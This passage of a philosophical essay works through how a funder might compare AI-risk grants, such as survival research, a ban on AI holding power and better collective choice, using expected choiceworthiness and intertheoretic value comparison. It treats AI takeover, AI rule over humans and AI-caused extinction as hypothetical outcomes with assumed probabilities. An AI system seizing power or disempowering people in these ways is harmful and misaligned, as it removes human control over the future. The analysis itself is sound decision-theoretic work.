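| Humans extinct, nothing of value left | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outcome scores 1 in the extinction column if humans are alive, and 1 in the disempowerment column if they are in charge. The potential column gives each outcome's value as a fraction of the flourishing future's value. A mediocre human future scores only 0.1 there, because people can stay in charge and still achieve very little of what was possible. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that even a society like ours without its obvious flaws might fall far short of the best feasible one. The 0.2 for AI rule averages over kind and unkind AI rulers.

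Multiplying each outcome's score by its probability and adding the results gives an expected score of 0.80 under the extinction definition, 0.60 under the disempowerment definition and 0.40 under the potential definition. We can apply Greaves's threshold to the last figure. If α is 90%, an outcome must be worth less than 0.04 to be a catastrophe, so only the empty world qualifies. If α is 50%, the cut-off rises to 0.2, so the mediocre future is also a catastrophe, but AI rule is not, because it is worth exactly 0.2. The funder's choice of α doesn't change the amounts in the table.

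People would probably dispute the 0.6 for AI successors more than any other score. Greaves thinks our extinction would be worse than that of other species because humans have unusual intelligence and an unusual capacity for wellbeing. She argues that if our replacements had both, replacing us need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even AIs without feelings might create many other beings with good lives. MacAskill similarly allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems arrived at the right moral view and acted on it.

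Someone who cares about humanity in particular, or about friendships, families and traditions that only humans can carry on, will want a lower score. This outcome stipulates that the machine successors are valuable, so a funder who thinks conscious AI is unlikely should keep the score at 0.6 and move some of the 5% probability to the row below.

### How moral views change the scores

Philosophers who write about human extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, only the process can be bad, so extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On these views, an AI that killed eight billion people would have done something terrible. But if it persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last generation died of old age, there might be nothing bad about the extinction.

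On further-loss views, the state of being extinct is also bad, because it prevents what would otherwise have come later. The loss might be the happiness of future people, art and science, unfinished projects, or the only beings in the known universe who can act for moral reasons. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes.

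Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Nearly all reject killing as a means. David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only if it happens because people choose not to have children.

The same five outcomes score differently under these views. Someone with an equivalence view would probably score the two outcomes in which humans go extinct about equally if people died in the same way in both, since nothing the successors achieved would make those deaths less bad. People with further-loss views disagree about how to score the outcome with successors. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible might score it above 0.6, while someone who mourns unfinished human projects might give it almost nothing. A pro-extinctionist might rank the empty world above the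 mediocre human future, at least if the deaths were not too terrible. Some projects that prevent extinction would then score below zero.

Greaves's yardstick depends on the same question, because it picks out very bad events only if early extinction is enormously bad. She lists people who might deny this: those who think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, those who give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, and those who count the harm humans do to animals. They could still regard a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but they would need another yardstick, which Greaves leaves open.

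Two people can also agree on every score in a column but disagree about how much is at stake. Both might score the outcomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 under the extinction definition. For one, the difference between 1 and 0 represents the early deaths of eight billion people, while for the other it also includes everyone who could have lived later, as many as 10⁵⁸ people by some estimates.

### Four options and their gains

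The funder has four options. *None* changes nothing. *Spare* is the survival research described earlier, which makes any AI that takes over more likely to keep humans alive. *Restrict* is a permanent ban on AI systems holding power. *Improve* helps people make better collective choices after the transition to advanced AI, one of the routes to a better future that MacAskill lists. The table shows how many percentage points each option adds to or subtracts from the chance of each outcome.

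| Option | Flourishing | Mediocre | AI rule | AI successors | Nothing of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Restrict | −4 | +14 | −6 | −1 | −3 |
| Improve | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability changes in each row sum to zero because some outcome has to happen. Restrict prevents some takeovers, but it also rules out some of the flourishing futures that people would have reached by giving AI systems real responsibility. Most of the probability it moves therefore goes to the mediocre future.

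The changes must be ones that the option would cause. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If they discovered the truth, they would rightly become more pessimistic, but the discovery would not have made their future worse. Similarly, a research project should not lose points for revealing that AI is more dangerous than the funder had thought, because the danger was already part of the baseline.

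To get an option's gain under a definition, we multiply each change by the outcome's score and add up.

| Option | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Potential definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| Restrict | −4 + 14 − 6 = 4 | −4 + 14 = 10 | −4 + 1.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −4.4 |
| Improve | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

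A gain of 1 equals moving one percentage point of probability from an outcome that scores 0 to one that scores 1. Spare ranks first under the extinction definition, Restrict under the disempowerment definition and Improve under the potential definition. In the earlier table, the ban reduced the chance of human extinction more than survival research did. Here the ban (Restrict) lowers it from 20% to 16%, while survival research (Spare) lowers it to 14%.

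### Surviving and flourishing

The potential column mixes two ways of doing good. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) separates them in a model. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

The full text, which MacAskill (2026) reposted as *Supplement*, defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well you think things could go, and gives it a value of 1. It gives the extinction of all life from Earth a value of 0, and defines a near-total loss as any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of that. In the funder's example, only the empty world is a near-total loss, so S is 0.85 and F is 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47.

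Some AI takeovers therefore lower S, while those that leave something of value behind lower F. MacAskill and Trammell admit this can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that distinction very blurry, and they do not think losing human control would make the future nearly worthless. The funder still has to draw this distinction, because the disempowerment column depends on it.

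*Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that divides an option's gain in the same way. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value given that we avoid it, then an option x improves on a baseline b by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the other futures better. With S as P and F as K, the potential column divides as follows.

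| Option | S | F | Gain from surviving | Gain from flourishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare | 0.91 | 0.45 | +2.8 | −1.6 | +1.2 |
| Restrict | 0.88 | 0.40 | +1.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 |
| Improve | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0 | +4.5 | +4.5 |

Spare lowers F because the futures it rescues are worth only 0.2 each and bring down the average. Restrict is a larger version of the world-government case, in that it makes catastrophe less likely but its net effect is still negative.

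MacAskill and Trammell use the model to argue that work on flourishing deserves about as much priority as work on survival. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 points of survival at 10% of the best value, a gain of 2% of a best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. The funder's F of 0.47 is much higher than theirs, and a lower F would leave more room for projects like Improve. But how much of a problem a grant would solve also depends on tractability. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which roughly cancels its advantage in being more neglected, and they call tractability their least certain estimate. If the example's numbers were meant as real estimates, Improve's 5 percentage points would be the hardest to defend.

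Scoring survival projects at the average value of the future can overstate their worth. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. But if a project prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in the badly run world. The expected F in the worlds it saves is therefore only 1.9%, and the project is worth about a fifth of its score. Spare could be overrated for the same reason. The AIs that would have killed everyone without the research may be worse rulers than average, in which case the 6 points should get less than 0.2 each.

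Even the score of 0 for the empty world is questionable. MacAskill and Trammell think that if humans alone died out, other animals would more likely than not develop a civilization eventually. They also think there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. An AI that filled space with worthless structures would keep those aliens out, so its effect on the value of the universe could be well below zero.

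### Combining the two kinds of uncertainty

The forum post *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* writes out the formula that joins the chances of outcomes to the credences in moral views. In the notation used here, it is

EC(A) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × P(Oⱼ | A) × CWᵢ(Oⱼ)

where P(Oⱼ | A) is the probability of outcome j if we choose option A, and CWᵢ now scores outcomes instead of options. For every pairing of a view with an outcome, we multiply the three numbers, and then we add up all the products.

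In the post's example, Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has credence 0.25 in a view on which harming fish scores −100, and 0.75 in a view on which it scores 0. On both views, enjoying the meal a lot scores 10. He thinks the fish curry has an 80% chance of harming fish and a 95% chance of being very enjoyable. For the tofu curry, he puts these chances at 10% and 50%. The expected choiceworthiness is −10.5 for the fish curry and 2.5 for the tofu curry, so he should order the tofu, even though the view he finds more likely favours the fish.

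We now give the funder a credence of 0.25 in the extinction definition, 0.35 in the disempowerment definition and 0.40 in the potential definition. If a point meant the same in every column, which nothing has yet established, the totals would be:

- Spare: 0.25 × 6 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.40 × 1.2 = 1.98
- Restrict: 0.25 × 4 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.40 × (−4.4) = 2.74
- Improve: 0.25 × 0 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.40 × 4.5 = 1.80

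The option "None" totals 0. The funder could also start by averaging the three scores for each outcome. A mediocre human future gets 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.04 = 0.64, and AI rule gets 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33. Spare moves 6 points of probability from an outcome worth 0 to AI rule, so it again totals 6 × 0.33 = 1.98.

The order does matter once the columns need rescaling. The funder has to rescale each column before combining it with the others. For views without a common unit, the post proposes adding up the scores across views first and rescaling the results afterwards. That cannot help, because the totals already mix mismatched units, and stretching or shifting the whole list leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

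The post also suggests that classifying a doubt as factual or moral makes no real difference, as long as we break it into sensible parts. This is right when all the scores share a unit. Otherwise, reclassifying a doubt can move it from one scale to another and change the totals.

### Is a definition enough of a moral view?

MEC weighs moral views, and a definition of catastrophe, treated as a moral view, leaves out much of what people value. Anyone whose moral view scored the outcomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 would be indifferent between people flourishing and people living in misery under a machine tyrant. Few people who define catastrophe as extinction are indifferent in this way.

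Greaves distinguishes descriptive terms from evaluative ones. Extinction is purely descriptive, because we can tell whether it has happened without deciding what is valuable. People with different values can therefore agree about which events are extinctions and still disagree about how bad they are. Lost value is evaluative, so people who define catastrophe by it agree that a catastrophe is very bad but disagree about which events qualify. The potential definition therefore includes a measure of badness, while the funder has to supply one under the extinction definition. Much the same is true of disempowerment.

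MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord allow a view to be partly specified, so the funder can treat the columns as simplifications and check how much they affect the results. Suppose the extinction column became 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, so that survival still counted for most but flourishing counted a little. The gains in that column would be 5.4 for Spare, 3.2 for Restrict and 0.5 for Improve, in the same order as before. The totals would be 1.83, 2.54 and 1.93, and Improve would overtake Spare for second place. Because a change of a tenth of a point can reverse their order, a funder choosing between those two would need to describe the extinction view more fully.

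Another objection is that the scores cover only outcomes. Someone might oppose Restrict, whatever it achieves, because enforcing it requires surveillance that violates people's rights. The forum post handles such objections by treating the act itself as an outcome. If a view condemns lying as such, "having lied" is an outcome that follows from lying with a probability of 1. The funder could add "having imposed mass surveillance" in the same way. MacAskill says that his own series also concerns good outcomes and leaves room for other duties, such as special obligations to people alive today, which he thinks generally favour work on survival.

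The objection that the definitions are not rivals is harder to answer. A person can be certain that survival, human control and a good future all matter. For that person, the weights 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 cannot be credences, because there is no doubt about which definition is right. They would have to be trade-off rates, such as how much extinction risk to accept for a given chance of keeping control. The weighted sum has the same form, but asking how likely each definition is to be correct would be the wrong way to choose the weights. A funder who finds this mixed view plausible should give it a fourth column with its own scores and credence, and keep the other three for the possibility that only one of these things matters.

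## Finding a common scale in what the definitions agree on

The totals of 2.74 for Restrict, 1.98 for Spare and 1.80 for Improve assume that a point is worth the same under all three definitions. Defending that assumption requires an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that a difference in value on one moral view is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another. The obvious place to look for such a comparison is in what the definitions already agree on, though some philosophers think none can be found there.

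### Why the unit stays open

Cardinal scores get their meaning from gambles. Valuable AI successors score 0.6 under the potential definition because someone who holds that definition would find a world of such successors as good as a 60% chance of the flourishing future and a 40% chance of the empty one. Sufficiently consistent preferences over gambles fix the ratio between any two gaps in the column. But the same preferences fit the column equally well if every score is multiplied by 100, so they can't show whether the gap between flourishing and emptiness is larger or smaller than a gap on someone else's view.

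MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument. It applies to any two views, however alike they are. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jennifer Carr calls the resulting difficulty the easy problem, because she thinks views that only rank their options raise a harder one. She imagines one view on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each gives one of them no weight.

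We can't work out how many human lives control is worth from either the extinction definition or the disempowerment definition, because control has no value under the first and bare survival has no value under the second.

### The sceptics

MacAskill and colleagues list Gracely among the philosophers who think that value differences are never comparable across theories, and John Broome among those who think they almost never are. Broome's example is two similar theories, total utilitarianism (maximize the sum of happiness) and average utilitarianism (maximize happiness per person). If we can't compare those two, it seems unlikely that we can compare utilitarianism with virtue ethics.

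Brian Hedden bases an argument on the same pair. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion, a gain of 6 billion units, while the average falls by half a unit. If we treat the units as equal, MEC favours the policy unless credence in the total view is below about 1 in 12 billion. Hedden finds this crazy. He argues that a different exchange rate doesn't help, because the average view will then dominate decisions about small population increases and the total view will dominate decisions about large ones.

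MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show only that some theories are hard to compare, and that other comparisons seem easy. If two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals count, they agree about every choice that affects only humans, so it is natural to say that saving a human life matters equally on both views. We also often compare people's moral opinions, as when we say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination.

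A sceptic can answer that the remark about James and Jane is only about rank. Perhaps James places extramarital sex somewhere between jaywalking and lying, and Jane places it between lying and murder. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the case of Sophie, who thinks eating chicken is probably fine but is unsure whether chickens have rights. Ranks alone would give her no reason to skip the chicken. Since skipping it does seem sensible, they argue, we must be comparing more than ranks. This argument will persuade people who already find moral hedging plausible, but a thorough sceptic will deny that Sophie has a reason to skip the chicken.

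They also reject the complaint that a comparison must be wrong if it lets one theory dominate. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to count the end of the world as less bad if Teller was right. Whether small chances of enormous stakes should settle a decision is a separate problem, which we discuss under fanaticism.

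Scepticism about a common scale applies more to some of the three definitions than to others. Someone who counts extinction as a loss of future lives and someone who counts it as a loss of future value have a lot in common, much like the two utilitarians. The disempowerment definition has less in common with either, like the view that only virtue matters.

### Anchoring on the empty world

Jacob Ross has proposed finding a pair of options whose difference in value the theories agree on, and using that difference as the common unit. For the funder, the natural pair is the flourishing human future and the world with nothing of value left, because every definition ranks the flourishing future at the top and the empty world at the bottom. If the gap between them is 1 on every view, the columns need no rescaling, so the original totals stand and Restrict still ranks first.

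We chose to write every column on a scale from 0 to 1, so the anchor needs a better justification than that shared scale. Andrew Sepielli suggested that if two theories agree on the ratio between two gaps, we can treat each gap as the same size in both theories. He has since withdrawn the idea because it leads to contradictions. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a utilitarian, who adds up years of life, and a prioritarian, who adds up the square roots of people's years to give extra weight to those who have had less.

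Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live another 9 years if we save her. On both the utilitarian and the prioritarian theory, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first. The gain per girl is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so by Sepielli's rule one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If Annie and Betty are 64 instead, the two gains are still equal on each theory, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals nearly twice as many utilitarian ones as before. The exchange rate therefore depends on which case we use to set it.

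Setting the gap to 1 on every view assumes that the definitions agree on its size. The disempowerment column has 0 for both the empty world and humans living under AI rule, so this assumption makes losing control exactly as bad under the disempowerment definition as losing everything of value is under the potential definition. A funder could believe that, but it is a strong claim about control, and nothing in the definition of disempowerment supports it.

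### How much error the ranking can take

Let one unit of the potential definition be worth k units of the other two. The totals are then:

- Spare: 0.25 × 6 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.40 × 1.2k = 1.5 + 0.48k
- Restrict: 0.25 × 4 + 0.35 × 10 − 0.40 × 4.4k = 4.5 − 1.76k
- Improve: 0.40 × 4.5k = 1.8k

Improve overtakes Restrict when 1.8k is greater than 4.5 − 1.76k, which happens at a k of about 1.26.

| k | Order of the three projects |
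|---|---|
| Below 1.14 | Restrict, Spare, Improve |
| 1.14 to 1.26 | Restrict, Improve, Spare |
| 1.26 to 1.34 | Improve, Restrict, Spare |
| Above 1.34 | Improve, Spare, Restrict |

If k is above about 2.56, Restrict scores below doing nothing. The funder doesn't need to know k precisely, but does need to know whether it is above or below 1.26, which the anchor does little to establish. If the potential definition's stakes are only 30% higher than the funder assumed, work on better collective choices replaces a permanent ban on AI systems holding power as the top-ranked intervention.

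Spare never comes first in this table, partly because k keeps the relative scale of the extinction and disempowerment definitions fixed. Spare would come first if a unit of the extinction definition were worth more than about 2.52 units of each of the other definitions.

### Anchoring on eight billion deaths

People who hold different definitions might agree more readily on how bad it is, in itself, for eight billion people to die early. MacAskill and colleagues use a shared judgment of this kind to compare a utilitarian who counts only existing people with one who also counts everyone who might live later. They say it is natural to assume that benefits to existing people matter equally on both views.

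By their estimate, even a one-in-ten chance that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species means 10 to 20 trillion more people in expectation. Suppose each life counts equally, and that in the empty world the extinction definition counts only the eight billion deaths, while the potential definition also counts the loss of 10 trillion future lives. Then k is about 1,250. If the disempowerment definition keeps the same unit as the extinction definition, Improve totals 2,250, Spare about 600 and Restrict about −2,200, so the potential definition in effect determines the choice by itself.

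But the same extinction scores can also represent the loss of everyone who might have lived later. The loss is then of roughly the same order under both definitions, and k is near 1. So the funder has to decide which loss the scores represent before using this anchor, and that decision could change k by a factor of a thousand.

The unit for the disempowerment definition has to come from something other than the deaths. In its pure form, the definition treats a world where AIs rule over living people as no better than one where everyone is dead, so the deaths add no badness.

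Suppose the extinction and potential definitions share a unit, because both count the lost future, and let d be the worth of one disempowerment unit on that scale. Spare then totals 1.98 and Improve 1.80, as before, while Restrict totals 3.5d − 0.76. Restrict ranks first only if d is above about 0.78. Below that, the funder should choose Spare.

### Using a mixed view as a bridge

A person's opinion about how to combine two values can help compare views that recognize only one of them. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether only pleasure matters, only artistic and scientific achievement matters, or both do, but is certain how to trade them off if both matter. It seems reasonable for him to use that trade-off to compare the two single-value views, assuming a unit of pleasure is worth the same whether or not achievement also matters.

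The funder may already have the necessary trade-off. The scoring exercise allowed for a fourth, mixed view, on which survival, control and the quality of the future all matter. Suppose that, on this view, a permanent loss of control with everything else unchanged is as bad as losing 30% of the future's value. If control is worth no more on the pure view than on the mixed one, d is 0.3 and Restrict's total drops to 0.29, far below the totals for Spare and Improve.

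Some people cannot state such a trade-off. Beth, another of MacAskill and colleagues' characters, thinks that if pleasure and achievement both matter, neither can outweigh the other by any definite amount. She can reasonably conclude that the pure views are incomparable too. A funder who has no idea how much prosperity would make up for lost self-government is in the same position.

Bridges can also contradict each other. Suppose you have some credence in each of three views. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth one of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth one of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two of pleasure. If each good has the same worth in every view that includes it, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure.

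Christian Tarsney, who defends comparisons based on shared kinds of reasons, holds that a good keeps its worth across theories by default, and that anyone who thinks otherwise needs an explanation. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes what the sceptic denies, since it requires people to have beliefs about comparisons already. The objection matters if the aim is to refute sceptics, but a funder who has beliefs about how control trades off against prosperity can still use Tarsney's default to check that those beliefs are consistent.

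### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues think comparisons between theories are true because there is a single scale of choiceworthiness that belongs to no theory in particular. They draw on a debate about whether a world exactly like ours, except that everything in it is twice as massive, would really be different. If facts about mass are only facts about which things are heavier than which, and by what ratio, the doubled world is the same as ours. If each object has a mass of its own, the doubled world is a real alternative. They take the second view of choiceworthiness, so doubling every difference in choiceworthiness within a theory produces a different theory, even though the two rank every gamble alike. They call the theory with larger gaps an amplified version of the other.

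Their main example is Sophie, who at first believes that everyone's welfare matters but her family's matters more, and later comes to think that everyone counts equally. She might have decided that family ties add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought, or that everyone is family, so strangers matter more. Her new ranking of options is the same either way. But disappointment would be fitting in the first case and a new sense of connection in the second, and the stakes in helping people are higher if everyone is family.

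We can ask a similar question about control. Imagine a funder who has always valued both human lives and self-government, and who now suspects that only self-government matters. If they think the value they saw in lives was an illusion, only the value they had always given to control remains, and d is small. If they think lives were as valuable as they had believed, but only because the people living them were free, then nearly all the old value belongs to control, and d is close to 1.

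Suppose the funder thinks d is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1, and holds the unit of the other two definitions fixed. The average d is 0.65, which gives Restrict 1.52 and Spare 1.98. The funder spreads their credence over versions of the disempowerment definition with different stakes, and chooses those versions by asking what led them to take the definition seriously. They therefore don't need to find a single correct exchange rate between control and everything else.

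The account depends on substantial metaphysical assumptions. MacAskill and colleagues concede that it works only on one view of what moral claims are about, and that theories tied to a rival view may remain incomparable with the rest. The account also leaves open how anyone could know which comparisons are true. They advise using the ordinary methods of moral philosophy, such as intuitions about cases, and changing one's beliefs no more than the arguments require. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, grants the universal scale for the sake of argument but warns that it allows a theory with high enough stakes to determine decisions even when one's credence in it is very low.

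### Comparisons as conclusions of good reasoning

Stefan Riedener has proposed a constructivist account that needs no such scale. On this account, a comparison between theories is true if an uncertain person would arrive at it by deliberating well about what to do. Good deliberation follows norms such as simplicity, coherence and conservatism. Conservatism means not assuming, without an explanation, that we have been badly and systematically wrong about the strength of our everyday reasons.

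This supports using eight billion deaths as the anchor when a funder compares concern for existing people with concern for everyone who might ever live. Our reasons not to let people die are as ordinary as any we have, so the funder should hold them constant across both views and add the reasons that come from future people. If the pure disempowerment definition is right, the funder has always been wrong to think that a death is bad even when it doesn't affect who is in control. Conservatism is therefore a reason to doubt that definition, and to move some credence to a view that values both lives and control, before trying to set the pure definition's unit.

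MacAskill and colleagues object to a related idea of Ross's, which they say Riedener has also endorsed, that what we should do under uncertainty determines how theories compare. They imagine Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her money to the very poor. It seems right for her to give because so much more is at stake if Singer is correct. Since the comparison of stakes explains why she should give, it cannot depend on the fact that she should.

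This is a serious objection to Riedener's account of what makes comparisons true. It is a weaker objection to his norms, because someone who believes in a universal scale also has to decide which amplified versions of a theory to take seriously, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend conservatism for that too.

### Views without precise numbers

Carr's hard problem concerns people who give some credence to a theory that only ranks the options. She suspects that hardly any credible theory is so uninformative. If a theory only ranked giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school, it would leave out that the second is slightly worse than the first and the third is vastly worse than both.

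She thinks it more plausible that some theories have only rough numbers. She compares them to the latitude of Chile, which is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* represents such a theory with a set of scoring functions, each one way of making the theory precise.

The funder can try this on the potential definition's score for human life under AI rule, which has been 0.2 so far. If that score is r, and k and d stay at 1, Spare totals 1.5 + 2.4r, Restrict 3.22 − 2.4r, and Improve 1.80. Suppose the funder thinks any r from 0.1 to 0.5 is an acceptable reading of the definition. Restrict beats Improve throughout that range, so the funder can rule out Improve. But Spare beats Restrict once r exceeds about 0.36, so the funder can't tell from the scores which of those two is better.

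A rule that forbids an option only if it does worse on every reading would permit both. Carr acknowledges that such rules can be extremely permissive when theories provide little more than a ranking. A short list of two would still help the funder.

### Where the scores come from

Carr has also argued that we can avoid comparing theories by assigning credences directly to how valuable each option might be. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the problem remains, because we still need a reason to think that these values share a unit.

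Extani can't decide which philosopher to trust, W. D. Ross or Peter Singer. Even if both had given him precise scoring functions, he would have no grounds for adding their scores together.

Inti's doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If animal suffering counts like human suffering, she still rates avoiding the fish at −1, because her disappointment would be the same, but rates eating it at −6. With equal credence in each possibility, eating scores −2.5 and avoiding scores −1, so she should avoid the fish. Aboodi thinks her comparison can be justified because she built both sets of scores herself, using the same unit.

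A funder who takes the extinction column from one author and the potential column from another is like Extani. So is a foundation whose board members each fill in the column for the definition they favour. The funder can get closer to Inti's position by choosing one familiar loss as a unit, such as the early deaths of a million people in a world that later recovers. For each definition, they then estimate how many such losses an outcome would equal if that definition were right. This comparison makes sense under the extinction and potential definitions. Under the pure disempowerment definition, the million deaths may count for nothing, so the funder has to use some loss of control as the unit instead.

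### The two-envelopes problem

If the funder is still unsure of k after trying all this, the result of averaging over its possible values can depend on the choice of unit.

The difficulty resembles the two-envelope puzzle. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2. That averages 1.25x, so swapping seems better. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat x as the same amount in both cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you are equally likely to gain or lose $10 by swapping, so on average it makes no difference.

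Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, describes a moral version of the problem. In it, you can spare either one human or two elephants some pain. You think it equally likely that an elephant counts as much as a human and that it counts a quarter as much. Measured in humans, the two elephants are worth either 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25, so you should help the elephants. Measured in pairs of elephants, the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, also an average of 1.25, so you should help the human.

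Now suppose the funder thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. We can compute each project's total for both values of k and average the two totals, first in units of the extinction and disempowerment definitions and then in units of the potential definition.

| Option | Average in extinction and disempowerment units | Average in potential units |
|---|---|---|
| Spare | (1.55 + 6.30) / 2 = 3.92 | (15.48 + 0.63) / 2 = 8.06 |
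| Restrict | (4.32 − 13.10) / 2 = −4.39 | (43.24 − 1.31) / 2 = 20.97 |
| Improve | (0.18 + 18.00) / 2 = 9.09 | (1.80 + 1.80) / 2 = 1.80 |

Improve wins by a wide margin in one column and comes last of the three projects in the other. Holding the extinction and disempowerment units fixed assumes that only the potential definition's stakes are in doubt. The case where those stakes are high dominates the average, so the result is the same as if k were 5.05. Holding the potential unit fixed assumes that only the stakes of the extinction and disempowerment definitions are in doubt, and the result is the same as if k were about 0.2. Oddly, a funder who measures everything in lives and control therefore funds Improve, which ranks highest under the potential definition, while one who measures everything in lost potential funds the ban.

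### Which solutions help the funder

The problem goes away if the uncertainty is factual. Reducing Suffering describes someone who values only a certain kind of brain activity and doesn't yet know how much of it elephants have. The amount in humans is known, so it provides a fixed unit, and the averages no longer conflict. Similarly, if the funder is unsure of k only because nobody knows how many people will ever live, the eight billion deaths count the same in every case, so the funder should average in that unit.

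Some people who compare the welfare of different species think this reply resolves much of the problem. They argue that we know suffering from our own experience but don't know how closely a chicken's experience resembles it. They conclude that we should fix the value of human suffering and treat how much a chicken's suffering counts by comparison as a factual question. This seems right for the part of the funder's doubt about AI successors that concerns whether machines would feel anything like what we feel.

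The same proposal includes the caveat that it provides no single unit when several things matter to us directly and we don't know how they compare. Life and self-government seem to be two such things. We know both firsthand, but that doesn't tell us how many lost lives would be as bad as a given loss of self-government.

Where the doubt really is moral, Tomasik thinks there is no correct way to average the views, because nothing determines how one view's units compare with another's. He prefers to imagine the views as factions in a parliament that divide the resources between them. We return to this approach when we discuss bargaining.

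A funder who insists on averaging could adjust all the units. When k is 10, they treat the potential unit as √10 times its normal size and the other units as 1/√10 of theirs, and when k is 0.1 they do the reverse. Each unit then has the same average size, so the result is the same as if k were 1, and Restrict ranks first. This treats the definitions alike, but it is a convention, based on no new information about how much is at stake.

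The funder can probably compare the extinction and potential definitions without the convention. Most of the doubt is about how many people will live, how well they will live, and whether the extinction definition counts them, and a human life serves as a unit throughout. The disempowerment definition is harder to put on the same scale. If the funder has a considered view about how much prosperity or safety they would give up for human control, they can use it to get a rough d and check whether it is above 0.78. Without such a view, the definitions have too little in common to fix the disempowerment definition's unit, and the funder has to get the scale from the pattern of the scores.

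## Setting the scale by the spread of scores: range normalization and variance voting

A funder who cannot say how many lives self-government is worth can still measure how widely the scores in each of the three columns are spread. Statistical normalization uses that spread to set the scale. The funder picks a measure of spread, such as the gap between the best and worst scores, and rescales each column so that the measure is the same in all three. The funder can then use MEC to add the columns up.

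Economists face the same problem when they compare people's preferences. Alice may prefer coffee to tea and Bob beer to vodka, but we can't tell from their separate scales whose preference is stronger. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord look for a solution that would work for both people and moral theories.

### What a normalization claims

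Suppose we give Alice's favourite drink the same score as Bob's favourite, and do the same with the drinks they like least. We might do this because we think they care equally. We might think Bob cares much more, but rescale his preferences because it seems unfair for one person's stronger preferences to decide everything. Or we might think there is no fact about who cares more, and adopt a common scale only because the two have to agree on something.

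Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave all three readings open for moral theories. For the funder, the spread of scores is poor evidence of what is at stake. Restrict scores 10 under the disempowerment definition because the funder happens to be considering a project that does a lot to preserve human control, which has no bearing on how bad losing control would be. Rescaling for fairness would override comparisons that the funder believes, and it appeals mostly to people who worry about views with tiny credence and enormous stakes. The remaining reading suits the funder best because it provides a scale when the search for a true one has failed. MacAskill and colleagues defend variance voting only for this purpose.

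### Rules for measuring the spread

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule in 2000, under the name "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". The rule gives every theory the same maximum score for its best available option and the same minimum score for its worst. This works like an election in which each voter scores every candidate from 0 to 10. Lockhart compared it to counting all votes equally, however strongly people feel.

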